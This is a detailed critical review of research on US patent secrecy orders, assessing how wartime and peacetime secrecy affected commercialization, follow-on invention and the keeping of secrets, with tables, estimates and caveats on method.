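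Two of the secret terms were in the 1938 catalogue but had disappeared by 1944. They were in print before anyone filed the patents, so a secrecy order is not an obvious reason for removing them. The cause may have been a change in wartime production or an error in the scanned text. Gross also repeated the search allowing for one misread letter, and the gap remained for whole words but faded for word stems. This looser search can match the wrong chemical, because some names, such as octane and octene, differ by only one letter.

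It is also unclear why the terms were missing. Most of the gap came from terms in other firms' patents, and only 13 of the secret terms came from Du Pont's own. Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, an early version of the study, listed four possible explanations:

- Du Pont held back its own inventions.
- It licensed or sold fewer inventions from other firms.
- It made fewer products that used other firms' undisclosed technology.
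- It sold the products but described them in different words.

If the last explanation is right, the catalogue shows that Du Pont was careful with its language and reveals nothing about sales.

Even if the delay at Du Pont was real, it would not show how much customers lost, because another firm may have sold a product that did the same job. Gross looked for wartime catalogues from Dow Chemical and American Cyanamid but couldn't find any. The result also may not apply to inventions that customers never see, such as a better manufacturing process, which a firm could use in its own factory without revealing much.

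The study found that terms from secret chemical patents were missing from one firm's catalogue during and shortly after the war, which is suggestive evidence of delayed sales in one industry. In a 2022 summary for the economics website VoxEU, Gross overstated this finding by writing that secret inventions were temporarily "precluded from being commercialised".

### How the claims changed between versions

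Gross's study changed considerably between the first working paper in February 2019 and the 2023 article in *Management Science*. In both versions, Gross claims that secrecy restricted commercialization and reduced follow-on invention, but the versions differ on what happened to patent owners.

In the 2019 abstract, Gross claimed that secrecy had reduced entry into patenting. The evidence was for whole patent classes: in the quarter of classes with the highest share of secret applications, the proportion of patents from first-time owners fell by nearly 10 percent after the war and did not recover until the mid-1950s. In another version of the abstract, Gross wrote more cautiously that secrecy had "temporarily hampered" entry. The claim was gone from the abstract by February 2020 and is not in the published one.

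In 2019, Gross left to future research the question of whether secrecy orders discouraged their recipients from inventing or patenting, and still described it as unanswered in the February 2020 revision. The results on individual owners came later. The first finding in the published abstract is that patenting shifted away from affected classes.

The Du Pont study stayed much the same, but Gross moved the detailed results to an appendix and shortened the discussion in the main text. That discussion covers only two of the four explanations, that Du Pont held back its own inventions or that it licensed and sold fewer outside inventions. It omits the possibility that the firm simply used different words.

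## Did wartime secrecy reduce the inventions that came after?

Secrecy orders could also hold back inventors who never received one. Gross looked for this effect in later patents. The results suggest that long secrecy reduced follow-on invention, but only when the owner of the secret invention was outside the wartime research programme. These owners held a minority of the secret patents.

### Long secrecy for 1940, short secrecy for 1945

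Most secrecy orders ended together in late 1945, so they kept applications from 1940 secret for longer than those from 1945. Gross's estimates rely on this difference.

Officials lifted some secrecy orders early, so the patent office had already granted 1,134 of the 6,353 secret patents in the data by the time the General Rescinding Order took effect. Gross compared patents by filing date rather than by how long each one was secret. This is sensible because officials may have released the less important inventions first, but they had no control over when an inventor applied.

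The analysis covers about 162,000 patents filed between July 1940 and June 1945. Gross recorded whether each had received at least one citation by 1979 and fitted this equation:

Y = βₜ × Secret + δₜ × Reviewed + α + γ + ε

- Y is 1 if any later patent cited the patent, and 0 if none did.
- Secret is 1 if the patent was under a secrecy order.
- Reviewed is 1 if officials considered the patent for secrecy, whether or not they then cleared it.
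- α is the usual level for patents of the same class and filing year.
- γ is the usual level for patents granted in the same year.
- ε is everything else.

The subscript t means β and δ have a separate value for each filing year. βₜ is the gap between secret and cleared patents filed that year. Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so βₜ would probably be positive if secrecy had no effect. If long secrecy reduced later invention, β should be lower for 1940 than for 1945.

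The γ term is there because nobody can cite a patent before it is granted. It also removes any loss caused by a late grant itself, so the estimates may understate the full effect of the delay.

### No effect overall, but a clear one for some owners

The table gives β in percentage points, calculated from Gross's estimates, next to the delay that secrecy added.

| Filing year | Added delay (years) | All owners | Wartime research contractors | Other owners |
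|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | 2.3 | −2.4 | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

For all owners together, the gap rose by 3 points between 1940 and 1945, which could easily be chance. For contractors it fell slightly, which could also be chance. For other owners it rose by 12.9 points:

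−0.065 + 0.129 = 0.064

Secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than cleared patents to receive a citation, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. If officials chose which patents to keep secret equally well in both years, the secret patents from 1940 should also have been about 6 points ahead. Long secrecy therefore seems to have lowered their chance of a citation by about 13 points, leaving about 13 of every 100 long-secret inventions without a recorded successor when they would otherwise have had one.

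A change this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but its size is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. The estimate hardly depends on the comparison group. Compared with patents that officials never reviewed, the secret patents went from 3 points behind in 1940 to 9 points ahead in 1945, a change of 12 points.

The gap mostly rises as the added delay shrinks, as one would expect if secrecy were the cause. But nearly half of the rise comes between 1944 and 1945, when the added delay hardly changed. This may be random variation, since the margin of error for each yearly change is about 8 points. The 1940 figure also covers only six months, when the review system was new. The rise since 1941, when secrecy added almost as much delay as in 1940, is still about 10 points.

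### What the "15 percent" figure means

Gross describes the result for these owners as secret patents from 1945 being nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. This is the same 12.9 points, expressed as a share of the average chance of a citation, 86 percent:

0.129 / 0.86 = 0.15

Popular summaries have made the figure more confusing. There was no detectable effect for secret patents in general, but *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a digest from NBER, the economic research organisation that issued the working paper, applies the figure to them and adds that the effect was weaker for firms doing war research. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says in its headline that secret patents from 1945 "were cited 15 percent more". That refers to the number of citations, for which Gross has a separate and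 much larger estimate.

### How many citations were lost

Gross writes that, among patents whose owners were not contractors, secret patents from 1945 had roughly 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940. The accompanying table gives 1.77, and the lower figure seems to be left over from an earlier draft.

Either figure may be too high. The model behind them adjusts for filing year and grant year but not for patent class, and secrecy orders shifted during the war from chemistry towards communications and electronics. If patents in those fields tended to receive more citations anyway, part of the estimated effect of shorter secrecy would be due to the difference between fields.

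Gross prefers a second approach, which does adjust for class. It estimates the chance that a patent reached a given number of citations. An asterisk marks changes that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

| Citations | Share of patents with at least this many | Change in the gap, 1940 to 1945 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 12.9* |
| 2 | 70% | 17.2* |
| 4 | 44% | 11.8 |
| 6 | 28% | 3.4 |
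| 8 | 18% | 16.6 |
| 10 | 12% | 9.0 |

Gross concludes that the effect is strongest at one or two citations and undetectable at higher numbers. The data are too imprecise to show that secrecy mainly affected minor inventions. All the estimates at higher numbers are positive, and the one for eight citations has a margin of error of about 23 points.

The two approaches also give different sizes for the loss. The average number of citations per patent equals the chance of at least one citation, plus the chance of at least two, and so on. Adding up the changes in the table, with rough values for the missing rows, gives about 1.2 extra citations per patent from the first ten citations. A ratio of 1.65 on an average of 4.5 citations would mean about three extra citations per patent. The rest would have to come from patents with more than ten citations, or from the missing adjustment for class.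 The 13-point estimate is therefore a safer guide than the ratio.

### Could something else explain the result?

The 13-point estimate changes little when Gross adjusts for the length of the patent, the number of inventors, the type of owner and the owner's pre-war patenting. It is 15 points when he compares patents with the same owner, 14 when he excludes the orders that officials lifted early, and 13 when he excludes weapons patents.

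Patents that officials reviewed and cleared did not gain on unreviewed ones from 1940 to 1945. The change was −1 point, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If sensitive inventions in general had become more important during the war, the cleared patents should also have gained. However, this comparison can't rule out that officials became better at picking the most important inventions from those they reviewed.

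The lack of a significant effect on firms' citations of their own patents is only weak evidence that secrecy did not affect them. The estimate is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so the true effect could be as large as the main one. Only 11 percent of patents received any such citation, which makes an effect hard to detect.

Gross also used a test by the economist Emily Oster to check whether factors missing from the data could explain the result. The test measures how far an estimate moves when researchers adjust for the factors they can observe, then calculates how strong the hidden factors would have to be, relative to the observed ones, for the true effect to be zero. For 1945, they would have to be about 3.5 times as strong, and researchers usually find anything above 1 reassuring.

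However, the answer depends on how much the hidden factors could explain in total. Following Oster's suggestion, Gross assumed that an equation that included them would explain 1.3 times as much as the existing one. The existing equation explains only about 5 percent of the variation in whether patents received a citation, so this leaves about 1.5 percent of the variation for everything hidden. An invention's true importance could well explain more than that, so 3.5 is less reassuring than it looks.

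A more basic objection is that the finding appears only after Gross splits the sample. Anyone who divides data into enough groups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance. But there was a historical reason to separate contractors from other owners. The gap also rose about 18 points more for other owners than for contractors, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Contractors also showed no detectable loss in Gross's separate analysis of which owners kept patenting.

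The effect on other owners is therefore probably real. If splitting the owners into groups isn't valid, only the estimate for all owners remains, and it is consistent with anything from a small benefit of long secrecy to a loss of about 8 points.

### Why contractors' inventions may have escaped

Wartime research contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. According to a 1942 OSRD memorandum, an applicant who needed to tell "reliable and responsible persons" about an invention to develop or manufacture it could petition for a change to the order. The applicant had to state the purpose and vouch for the people. According to NBER, contractors received permission to share "sometimes — if not often".

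At the August 1945 meeting about ending the secrecy orders, a representative of the Petroleum Administration for War said that strict secrecy would have greatly hampered the oil industry's war work. The industry had therefore worked out a system of general permits for exchanging information.

If sharing explains the contractors' result, keeping an invention secret from the public may do little harm to later research as long as the people most likely to build on it can still see it.

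An early draft of the study tested this idea on synthetic rubber. In December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest rubber companies agreed to exchange technical information and license patents to one another. The draft compared each later rubber patent with the most similar earlier secret patent from these five companies, and with their most similar earlier open patent. Later patents resembled the secret ones less. In 1944 and 1945, this gap was only about half as large for the five companies' patents as for outsiders' patents. Before the agreement, the gap did not clearly differ between the two groups.

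This fits the sharing explanation, although the published version omits the test. The shortfall is not good evidence of harm, because there were fewer secret patents than open ones, and the best match from a smaller group is usually less close. The difference between members and outsiders is more informative, but it comes from a single industry.

The contractors' result has other possible explanations. Contractors were mostly large firms with well-known laboratories, so other inventors may have learned about their work quickly after the war. Ordinary military classification also covered much of the wartime research. If it restricted contractors' inventions whether or not they were under secrecy orders, an order would have made little difference. Gross's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

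### The evidence from new words

Gross counted 561 new word stems in the titles of non-contractors' patents filed between July 1940 and December 1944. None of the new stems from 1945 came from a secret patent.

Word stems in later titles show the same pattern as the citations. Stems from the secret patents of 1940 appeared about 63 percent less often than stems from cleared patents of the same year. By 1944 the order had reversed, and stems from secret patents appeared about 2.4 times as often. The use of stems from cleared patents did not change significantly.

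These differences are so large that they are hard to believe as estimates of secrecy's effect. The equation for words adjusts only for filing year, so it compares words from different technologies. The number of secret words is also tiny. Word stems from secret 1940 patents were less likely than stems from cleared ones to reach 10, 20, 30 and 50 later uses, by exactly two-thirds, one-third, one-third and one-sixth respectively. Such neat fractions suggest that the comparison involves only a handful of words. The result supports the direction of the citation finding but provides little evidence of its size.

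### A "lost generation" of inventions

A secret invention might receive fewer citations for several reasons. Inventors might build on it later than they otherwise would have, or forget it permanently. The inventions that would have followed during the secret years might also never appear, while later work proceeds as usual. Gross calls this last possibility a "lost generation".

To distinguish between them, Gross estimated the chance of a citation from patents filed a given number of years after the original. The table shows how much the gap between secret and cleared patents rose from 1940 to 1945, for owners who were not contractors:

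| Years after the original filing | Average chance of a citation | Change in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 14% | 22.7* |
| 4 | 18% | 18.6* |
| 5 | 19% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 16% | 6.7 |
| 15 | 12% | 7.0 |
| 20 | 9% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 6% | 3.5 |

The difference is concentrated in patents filed three and four years later and then fades. If secrecy had only postponed follow-on inventions, the long-secret patents should have caught up with extra citations later, making the difference clearly negative, but there is no sign of this. Gross therefore favours the lost generation explanation over permanent forgetting.

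The evidence against permanent forgetting is weaker. The estimated losses at ten and fifteen years are about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with average probabilities of 16 and 12 percent. These estimates could be due to chance, but they could also reflect a lasting loss that the data are too imprecise to confirm.

The lack of citation records from before February 1947 could also make the table show a loss where there was none. A patent filed in 1943, three years after an original from 1940, was often published before that date, so its citations are missing. For originals from 1945, the corresponding patents date from 1948, and their citations are all on record. If secrecy had no effect and secret patents were always ahead because they were more important, their lead would still look smaller in 1940 than in 1945 because fewer citations from the early years survive.

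Patents kept secret for a long time also could not be cited for much of this period. An examiner might have finished with a 1943 application before the secret patent came out, in which case no citation would show the connection between the two inventions. Gross adjusts for delays in granting the original patent after February 1947, but not for earlier delays.

Originals from 1942 largely avoid both problems. Patents filed three years after them usually came out in the late 1940s, when the citation record was complete and most of the secret patents were public. At three years, the gap between secret and cleared patents was about 15 points higher for originals from 1945 than for those from 1942. Missing records therefore probably do not fully explain the lost generation, although this estimate is rough and the gap does not rise steadily over the years in between.

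Gross's claim in a VoxEU summary that the policy "may have wiped out a full generation of follow-on invention" is too strong. The finding excludes contractors, who held most of the secret patents, and for other owners it shows a lower chance of a citation, not the disappearance of all later work.

### How large was the total loss?

If contractors held 60 to 80 percent of the 6,353 secret patents in the data, other owners held roughly 1,300 to 2,500. Even if long secrecy lowered the chance of a recorded successor by the full 13 points for all of these, it would have left only about 170 to 330 inventions without one. The number of lost follow-on inventions could be much larger, since one invention can have many successors.

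The data also leave out some of the inventions that secrecy may have affected most. Gross identified 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the likely total. A quarter of the 8,475 had not become patents by 1979, because the applicants had abandoned them or the government still kept them secret. The estimates exclude these inventions because there were no patents to cite. Some of the applications whose secrecy orders Gross could not identify probably ended up in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect smaller.

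Gross excluded Manhattan Project patents. The general order of 1945 did not release them, and they took an average of 10 to 12 years to be granted. Most dated from 1945 and 1946, so including them would have put some of the inventions kept secret longest into the group meant to represent the shortest secrecy. The exclusion makes sense, but it means the results cannot show how a decade of secrecy affects later research.

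It is also unclear whether the total amount of invention fell. Before, during and after the war, patenting grew faster in the quarter of classes with the most secrecy orders than in classes with none. Patenting in the most affected classes dipped between 1946 and 1948 and then resumed its earlier growth. The dip could be a delayed effect of secrecy, but the government was also winding down its wartime research then. Some of the research counted as lost may instead have moved elsewhere in the same field.

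## What did peacetime secrecy orders do to later invention?

The wartime records show which later patents cited a secret invention, but not what other inventors did while it was still hidden. De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the periods during and after secrecy for peacetime orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. While the orders were in force, the older public patents that the secret inventions cited received about 41 percent fewer citations than similar patents cited by open inventions. They did not catch up in the five years after the orders were lifted. Secrecy probably reduced later invention, but a loss of about a third is a safer estimate than 41 percent.

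### What the 41 percent refers to

Suppose a 1978 patent describes a ceramic, and in 1986 an engineer uses it in a heat-resistant coating. If the coating is public, four later patents cite the ceramic. Two improve the coating, and two use the ceramic for something unrelated. If the coating is under a secrecy order, the two unrelated patents still appear, but only one of the improvements does, from someone who had a similar idea independently.

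While the coating is secret, researchers can count citations to the ceramic, which fall from four to three. This drop of a quarter is smaller than the coating's loss of half its successors.

The study's 41 percent figure describes the same kind of loss as the ceramic example. It covers all research that builds on the older patent, including work unrelated to the secret invention. The share of the secret invention's own successors that never appeared could be higher, but the data can't show how much higher. The data also omit any successor that doesn't cite the older patent.

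Multiplying the loss per antecedent by the number of antecedents would not give the total loss either. The secret patents in the matched sample cited about twelve earlier patents each, and a single missing invention might have cited several of those earlier patents, so it would be counted more than once.

### From 2,542 secret patents to 505 antecedents

The patent office's public files include the letters that imposed, renewed and lifted each secrecy order. The researchers started with patents filed in 1982 because earlier files don't reliably show when an order ended. They stopped at 2000 because a new law then required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing instead of when the patent was granted.

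They found 2,542 patents whose secrecy orders the government had later lifted, and dropped 421 with foreign owners. For the remaining 2,121, they looked for comparable open patents among 123,618 whose examiners had also handled at least one secret patent. They matched patents by class and filing year, which left 1,941 secret patents to compare with 46,291 open ones.

They then matched the antecedents, the older patents that the secret and open patents cited. The secret patents cited 16,146 of these and the open ones cited 410,377. Two antecedents matched if they had the same class, filing year, type of owner (American or foreign) and number of citations received by the year of the secrecy order. This left only 1,313 antecedents of secret patents and 3,176 control antecedents.

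Finally, the researchers kept only secrecy orders that lasted more than three years. The median patent took about 23 months to be granted, so a short order hid little that would otherwise have been public. This left 505 antecedents of 297 secret patents and 1,244 control antecedents.

Those 297 are 14 percent of the 2,121 secret patents with American owners. Before the three-year cut, the matched secret patents had about as many claims and later citations as the full set, so the matching did not obviously favour important inventions. The largest class was a general one for materials, and radar and explosives were also among the most common.

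A more serious gap is that the study includes only orders that ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 5,909 orders were in force in 1993, in the middle of the study period. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that agencies lifted only 28 orders in fiscal 2017. The study therefore largely misses the inventions the government most wanted to hide.

### How large was the loss?

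The table shows the average number of citations each group gained in each period, calculated from the study's running totals. The periods for a control antecedent are based on the dates of the secret patent the researchers linked it to.

| Period | Antecedents of secret inventions | Control antecedents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0% |
| From the order to publication | 2.33 | 3.72 | −37% |
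| First three years after publication | 0.88 | 1.56 | −44% |
| Next two years | 0.46 | 0.95 | −52% |

The researchers required the numbers in the first row to be equal, so the match is not evidence that the method works. They matched only total citations, so one patent may have been gaining citations quickly when the order arrived while its partner had gained most of its citations years earlier.

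The main estimate adjusts for patent class, filing year and features such as the number of claims. It puts the loss during secrecy at 1.35 citations per antecedent, with a margin of error of about 0.5. The 41 percent comes from dividing this by 3.31, the average for both groups together:

1.354 / 3.313 = 0.41

The control group is the natural baseline because it shows what would have happened without secrecy. Relative to its average of 3.72 citations, the loss is 36 percent. Five years after publication, the estimated loss is 2.48 citations, which is 40 percent of the control group's average and 45 percent of the joint average.

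These estimates use ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a straight-line equation, which can give heavy weight to the few patents with very many citations. The researchers also tried a negative binomial model, which suits counts that are mostly small but occasionally very large. With this model, the loss was 29 percent of the joint average during secrecy and 33 percent after five years.

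These lower figures may be slightly too low. A count model estimates a proportional change, and converting that into a number of citations requires choosing which patents to apply it to, a choice the study does not explain. The two groups hardly differ in their recorded features, so the simple comparison of averages, which shows a 37 percent loss, is a useful check.

Limiting the sample to orders of at least six years gave losses of 43 percent during secrecy and 48 percent after five years, only slightly above the original 41 and 45 percent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues take the increase as a sign that longer secrecy does more damage. The loss in citations grew more, from 1.35 to 1.77, but a longer order also gives the control antecedents more time to gather citations.

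### Why did the citations not recover?

Even after the secret patents were published and anyone could build on them, the control antecedents kept gaining citations almost twice as fast. The researchers interpret this as a lost generation of inventions, the term Gross used for the wartime loss. In *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* (2024), an announcement by EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, de Rassenfosse explains that knowledge creation had "taken a different path". Engineers who had moved to other problems while the patents were secret may have had little reason to return.

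This is plausible, but a hidden difference between the groups would also explain it. If the antecedents of secret inventions had poorer prospects from the start, they would have fallen behind whether or not the information was public. If missing information were the main cause, one might expect the gap to narrow after release. Instead it widened in percentage terms, and was widest four and five years after publication.

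### Is the citing patent itself in the count?

Every antecedent has at least one citation, from the secret or open patent that brought it into the sample. The paper gives the years over which the researchers counted citations and explains that they left out foreign citations and owners' citations of their own patents, but it does not make clear whether they also left out the citation that brought each antecedent into the sample.

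The gap would be the same whether they counted the built-in citation for both groups or for neither. But if they counted it only for the control antecedents, it would account for 1 of the 1.35 missing citations.

The other results make this unlikely. The gap was only 0.17 for orders that lasted less than a year, and a one-sided count should have produced a much larger one. Citations from secret patents might instead have entered the count late, when the office published the patents. That would not affect the five-year estimate, which is larger than the estimate for the secret years.

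### The evidence from similar wording

The researchers repeated the analysis with their text measure, which uses a Google model. The measure represents each patent as a list of numbers and compares patents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. For each antecedent, the researchers took the 100 most similar patents and kept the American ones in the same class as the secret or open invention that had cited the antecedent. They then counted how many of these appeared in each period.

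| Similarity to the antecedent | Loss during secrecy | Loss up to five years after publication |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.80 | 24% | 28% |
| Above 0.85 | 53% | 52% |

The percentages again use the joint average. They support the citation result, because no examiner or attorney decides whether two texts are similar. The loss also seems greater among the patents closest to the antecedent, where most of the secret invention's successors should be.

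The text evidence is less clear about whether similar patents stayed scarce after release, because the result depends on how the researchers counted them. In a 2020 working paper, de Rassenfosse and colleagues counted from the 50 most similar patents and set no minimum similarity score. The shortfall was 0.69 patents at publication, 0.70 three years later and 0.84 after five years, so nearly all of it arose while the inventions were secret. In the published version, which set a minimum score of 0.80, the shortfall grew from 0.82 to 2.25.

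### Were the two groups really comparable?

The researchers checked for hidden differences using a case where secrecy should have had no effect. About 100 of the matched secret patents had orders lasting less than a year, which would usually have ended before the patent office was ready to publish. If the antecedents of secret inventions generally had poor prospects, the antecedents of these patents should have fallen behind too.

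These antecedents did not fall detectably behind in citations. While the orders were in force, the estimated loss was 0.17 citations, or 18 percent, but the period was so short that a loss of 41 percent would also fit the data. In the more informative five-year result, the antecedents were 0.24 citations ahead, with a margin of error of about 1.1, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 45 percent.

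This suggests that the choice of an invention for secrecy does not by itself explain the gap. But agencies decided each year whether to renew an order, and they presumably dropped orders on inventions that turned out not to matter, so the test cannot show whether inventions that stayed secret for many years belonged to unusual lines of research.

With the stricter match, which required the secret and open inventions to share a cited patent, the loss rose to 50 percent during secrecy and 55 percent after five years. They describe the effect as more pronounced in this sample, but whether it is depends on the model. In the 2020 paper, a Poisson model (another method for counts) gave a loss of 29 percent with the stricter match and 32 percent with the original one. It is safer to conclude only that the loss remains under the stricter match.

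Any remaining bias could go in either direction. Wartime officials tended to choose inventions that later attracted more citations than average. If peacetime agencies did the same, research around the secret inventions would have been more active than in the control group without the orders, and the true loss would be larger than the estimate. But fewer civilians may build on research with a mainly military use, which would make the true loss smaller than the estimate.

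A result reported only in the working paper hints at such a difference. Patents owned by government agencies cited the antecedents of secret inventions more often than the control antecedents, by 0.076 citations against an average of 0.129. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that agencies could still see the secret inventions and kept building on them. But agencies may have been more interested in this research all along, which would also explain why they wanted it secret. And if the count includes the built-in citations, agency-owned secret patents would automatically raise the figure.

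A decline in military research after the Cold War could also explain why inventors dropped these lines of work. The researchers found no significant difference between orders from the Cold War years and later ones, which is some evidence against this explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because many orders from the late 1980s were still in force in the 1990s.

### Fewer inventions, or fewer patents?

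The missing citations could still mean that firms kept inventing but stopped patenting, or that their later inventions are also under secrecy orders. So the researchers checked whether the loss was limited to firms and fields where people had reason to think about secrecy orders. The table shows the loss while the orders were in force, as a share of each row's joint average. The last two rows come from the working paper.

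| Citations from | Average | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | 2.20 | 0.60 | 27% |
| Other owners | 1.26 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Classes with secrecy orders | 2.67 | 1.12 | 42% |
| Classes without secrecy orders | 0.63 | 0.24 | 38% |
| The same class as the secret or open invention | 1.77 | 1.11 | 63% |
| Different classes | 1.54 | 0.24 | 16% |

All of these losses are statistically significant except the one for different classes.

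The loss of citations was larger among other owners than among defence contractors, whereas one would expect the reverse if firms were merely avoiding the patent office. The contrast is less certain in the working paper's Poisson estimates, which show a loss of 0.42 citations from contractors and 0.39 from others. But both models show a loss among the other owners, who had little reason to avoid patents.

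Another possible explanation for the contractors' smaller loss is that some of them learned of the secret inventions through their government work and continued to build on them.

The loss in classes that had no secrecy orders during the period is also hard to explain by avoidance, although these classes supplied less than a fifth of the citations. When the working paper leaves out citations from owners who had received a secrecy order, the loss is still 41 percent, so the missing patents were not just follow-up work by inventors under secrecy orders.

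Most of the missing citations would have come from the secret invention's own field, which fits the idea that people could not build on what they could not see. By five years after publication, there was also a 26 percent loss in citations from other classes.

Together, these results make it more likely that follow-on invention itself fell than that inventors only patented less of it. They do not show that total invention fell, since some of the research may have moved to inventions not under secrecy orders.

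### The missing document and the silenced inventor

De Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of withholding the patent document from that of silencing the inventor, but they looked for a sign that the document mattered. Engineers who work near one another often share knowledge in person or tackle similar problems, so distant engineers should depend more on written sources. The researchers therefore sorted citations by the distance between the owners of the citing and cited patents, using only antecedents with American owners.

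| Distance | Average citations | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 km | 1.20 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 0.68 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Over 1,000 km | 2.32 | 0.77 | 33% |

They found no detectable loss within 500 km, including within 100 km, but clear losses farther away. They take this as evidence that patent documents spread knowledge.

The evidence that more distant owners lost a larger share of citations is thin. The estimate for nearby owners has a margin of error of about 0.42 citations, so they could have lost anywhere from none to about half of their citations. That range includes the 33 percent loss found for owners more than 1,000 km away. The share lost also does not rise steadily with distance.

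The distances are also measured from the owner of the antecedent, who is usually not the inventor under the secrecy order. In the earlier example, the test would compare engineers near the maker of the ceramic with those farther away, although the maker of the coating held the hidden knowledge. Even a perfect measure of distance would not isolate the effect of the document, since distant engineers would also miss the inventor's papers and conference talks.

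### How the design differs from the wartime study's

| | Wartime study | Peacetime study |
|---|---|---|
| Citations counted | To the secret patents | To older patents that the secret ones cited |
| Period covered | Citing patents granted from 1947 | During secrecy and five years after |
| Comparison | Longer secrecy with shorter | More than three years of secrecy with none |
| What determined the length of secrecy | Mostly the filing date | Yearly decisions by agencies |
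| Main estimate | 13 points lower chance of any citation, for non-contractors | 41 percent fewer citations |

The 13 points and the 41 percent measure different things, so their sizes are not comparable. The wartime design better accounts for officials choosing important inventions for secrecy, and it depends less on their judgment of how long each should stay secret. The peacetime design has a more complete citation record and can show what happened while the inventions were hidden. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement that secrecy reduced later invention is stronger evidence than either result alone.

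The two studies agree less about the "lost generation". Gross found that the loss was concentrated in patents filed three and four years after the secret invention, and then faded. In the peacetime data, the citation gap was still growing five years after release. Neither study found that follow-on invention caught up.

Gross sorted the secret inventions by owner and found no detectable loss for those that belonged to wartime research contractors. De Rassenfosse and colleagues instead sorted the later patents by owner, and did not report whether the loss depended on who owned the secret invention. Many peacetime orders cover work by government employees and contractors. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, private inventors received 39 of the 132 new orders in fiscal 2017 and 43 of the 85 in fiscal 2018. If the mix was similar in the 1980s and 1990s, much of the peacetime sample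 came from owners who had a government customer, as the wartime contractors did. The peacetime loss may have come mainly from private inventors' patents, or contractors may have had less freedom to share secret work than during the war. Splitting the peacetime sample by the owner of the secret patent would help settle this.

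## Did the orders keep the secrets, and was the cost justified?

The wartime secrecy orders probably helped keep new technology out of public view until 1945. Neither of the two main studies measured what foreign governments learned despite the orders, or what they would have done with more information. Researchers can therefore estimate some of the harm secrecy caused, but cannot tell whether its benefits justified that harm.

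### New words before and after 1945

Gross used the same 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles to test whether the orders kept inventions secret. If the inventions had become widely known, other people should have started using those words.

The first test measured the share of non-secret patents that used each stem anywhere in their text, for every year from 1935 to 1955. The second measured each stem's share of all the words printed each year in Google Books, a large collection of scanned books, for the 1,089 stems that appear there. In both tests, Gross left out the 10% of stems used most before they appeared in a patent title, because these were already ordinary language.

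The two tests gave the same result. Before 1945, the use of stems from secret patents rose no faster than the use of other new stems. The use of stems from secret patents jumped in 1945, and the difference lasted for years.

Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so one would expect other people to pick up the words for them quickly. The fact that this happened only from 1945 suggests that something had held the words back. Stems from patents that officials reviewed and cleared show no such jump, so an interest in military subjects after the war is not an obvious explanation. (One sentence in the article reports an effect for cleared patents in the first test, but the article's tables and the VoxEU summary by Gross report none. The sentence is probably missing a "no".)

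It is less clear that the secrecy orders held the words back. The General Rescinding Order took effect on 30 November 1945, so many of the orders were in force for the first eleven months of 1945, the year the jump began. Officials had lifted some orders earlier that year, but books take months to write and print. The timing fits the end of wartime security in general at least as well as the end of the orders. Gross acknowledges that ordinary military classification ran alongside the orders, and asks only whether the orders worked as part of these broader measures.

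Counting words can show that a subject was little discussed, but this is weaker evidence than showing that nobody knew how an invention worked. Two of the example words in the VoxEU summary illustrate the problem. "Fission" became a common word after the atomic bombings of August 1945, although most nuclear patents stayed secret for years. "Penicillin" had been in print since 1929, when Alexander Fleming named it, so a secrecy order could hide a new way of producing the drug but not the word.

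### Hidden from the public or from the enemy?

A spy who copied a secret application would have left no trace in American patents or published books. The atomic bomb, for example, would have counted as a well-kept secret under Gross's tests because the public knew nothing about it, even though Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, was passing details of it to the Soviet Union.

Gross claims only that the policy kept sensitive technology "out of public view". In its one-line summary of the study, NBER goes further and says that secrecy "kept inventions out of enemy hands", but the study's tests can't show that.

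A secrecy order also cannot prevent a foreign laboratory from making the same invention. Germany had its own radar before the war began. The patent lawyer Locke (2019) explains in *The Invention Secrecy Act* that the peacetime law has the same limit, because it covers only inventions made in the United States. Wartime officials recognised the problem in principle and could lift an order if the enemy already had comparable technology, but they first had to find out what the enemy had.

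There is no similar test for the peacetime orders. Nestor criticises the gap that lets inventors disclose an invention before filing, but it may matter less than it seems. Most other countries refuse to patent anything that is already public, and Locke points out that inventors who know this generally keep quiet until they have filed. Neither author has figures on how many sensitive inventions are disclosed this way.

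### What a full accounting would need

For a single invention, the calculation would look like this:

net benefit = (p₁ − p₂) × H − (F + P + D)

- p₁ is the chance that an adversary uses the invention if it is public.
- p₂ is the chance that an adversary uses it despite a secrecy order, through spying or independent discovery.
- H is the harm that this use would cause.
- F is the value of the follow-on inventions that secrecy prevents.
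- P is the owner's loss, minus anything that other firms at home gain from it.
- D is the cost of work that other people duplicate because they don't know about the invention.

Suppose an adversary would have a 50 percent chance of using an invention if it were public and a 30 percent chance if it were under a secrecy order, and that its use would cause $100 million in harm. The order is then worth $20 million (0.2 × $100 million) before subtracting its costs. If the adversary was about to make the same invention anyway, the two chances are nearly equal and the order is worth almost nothing, however dangerous the invention is.

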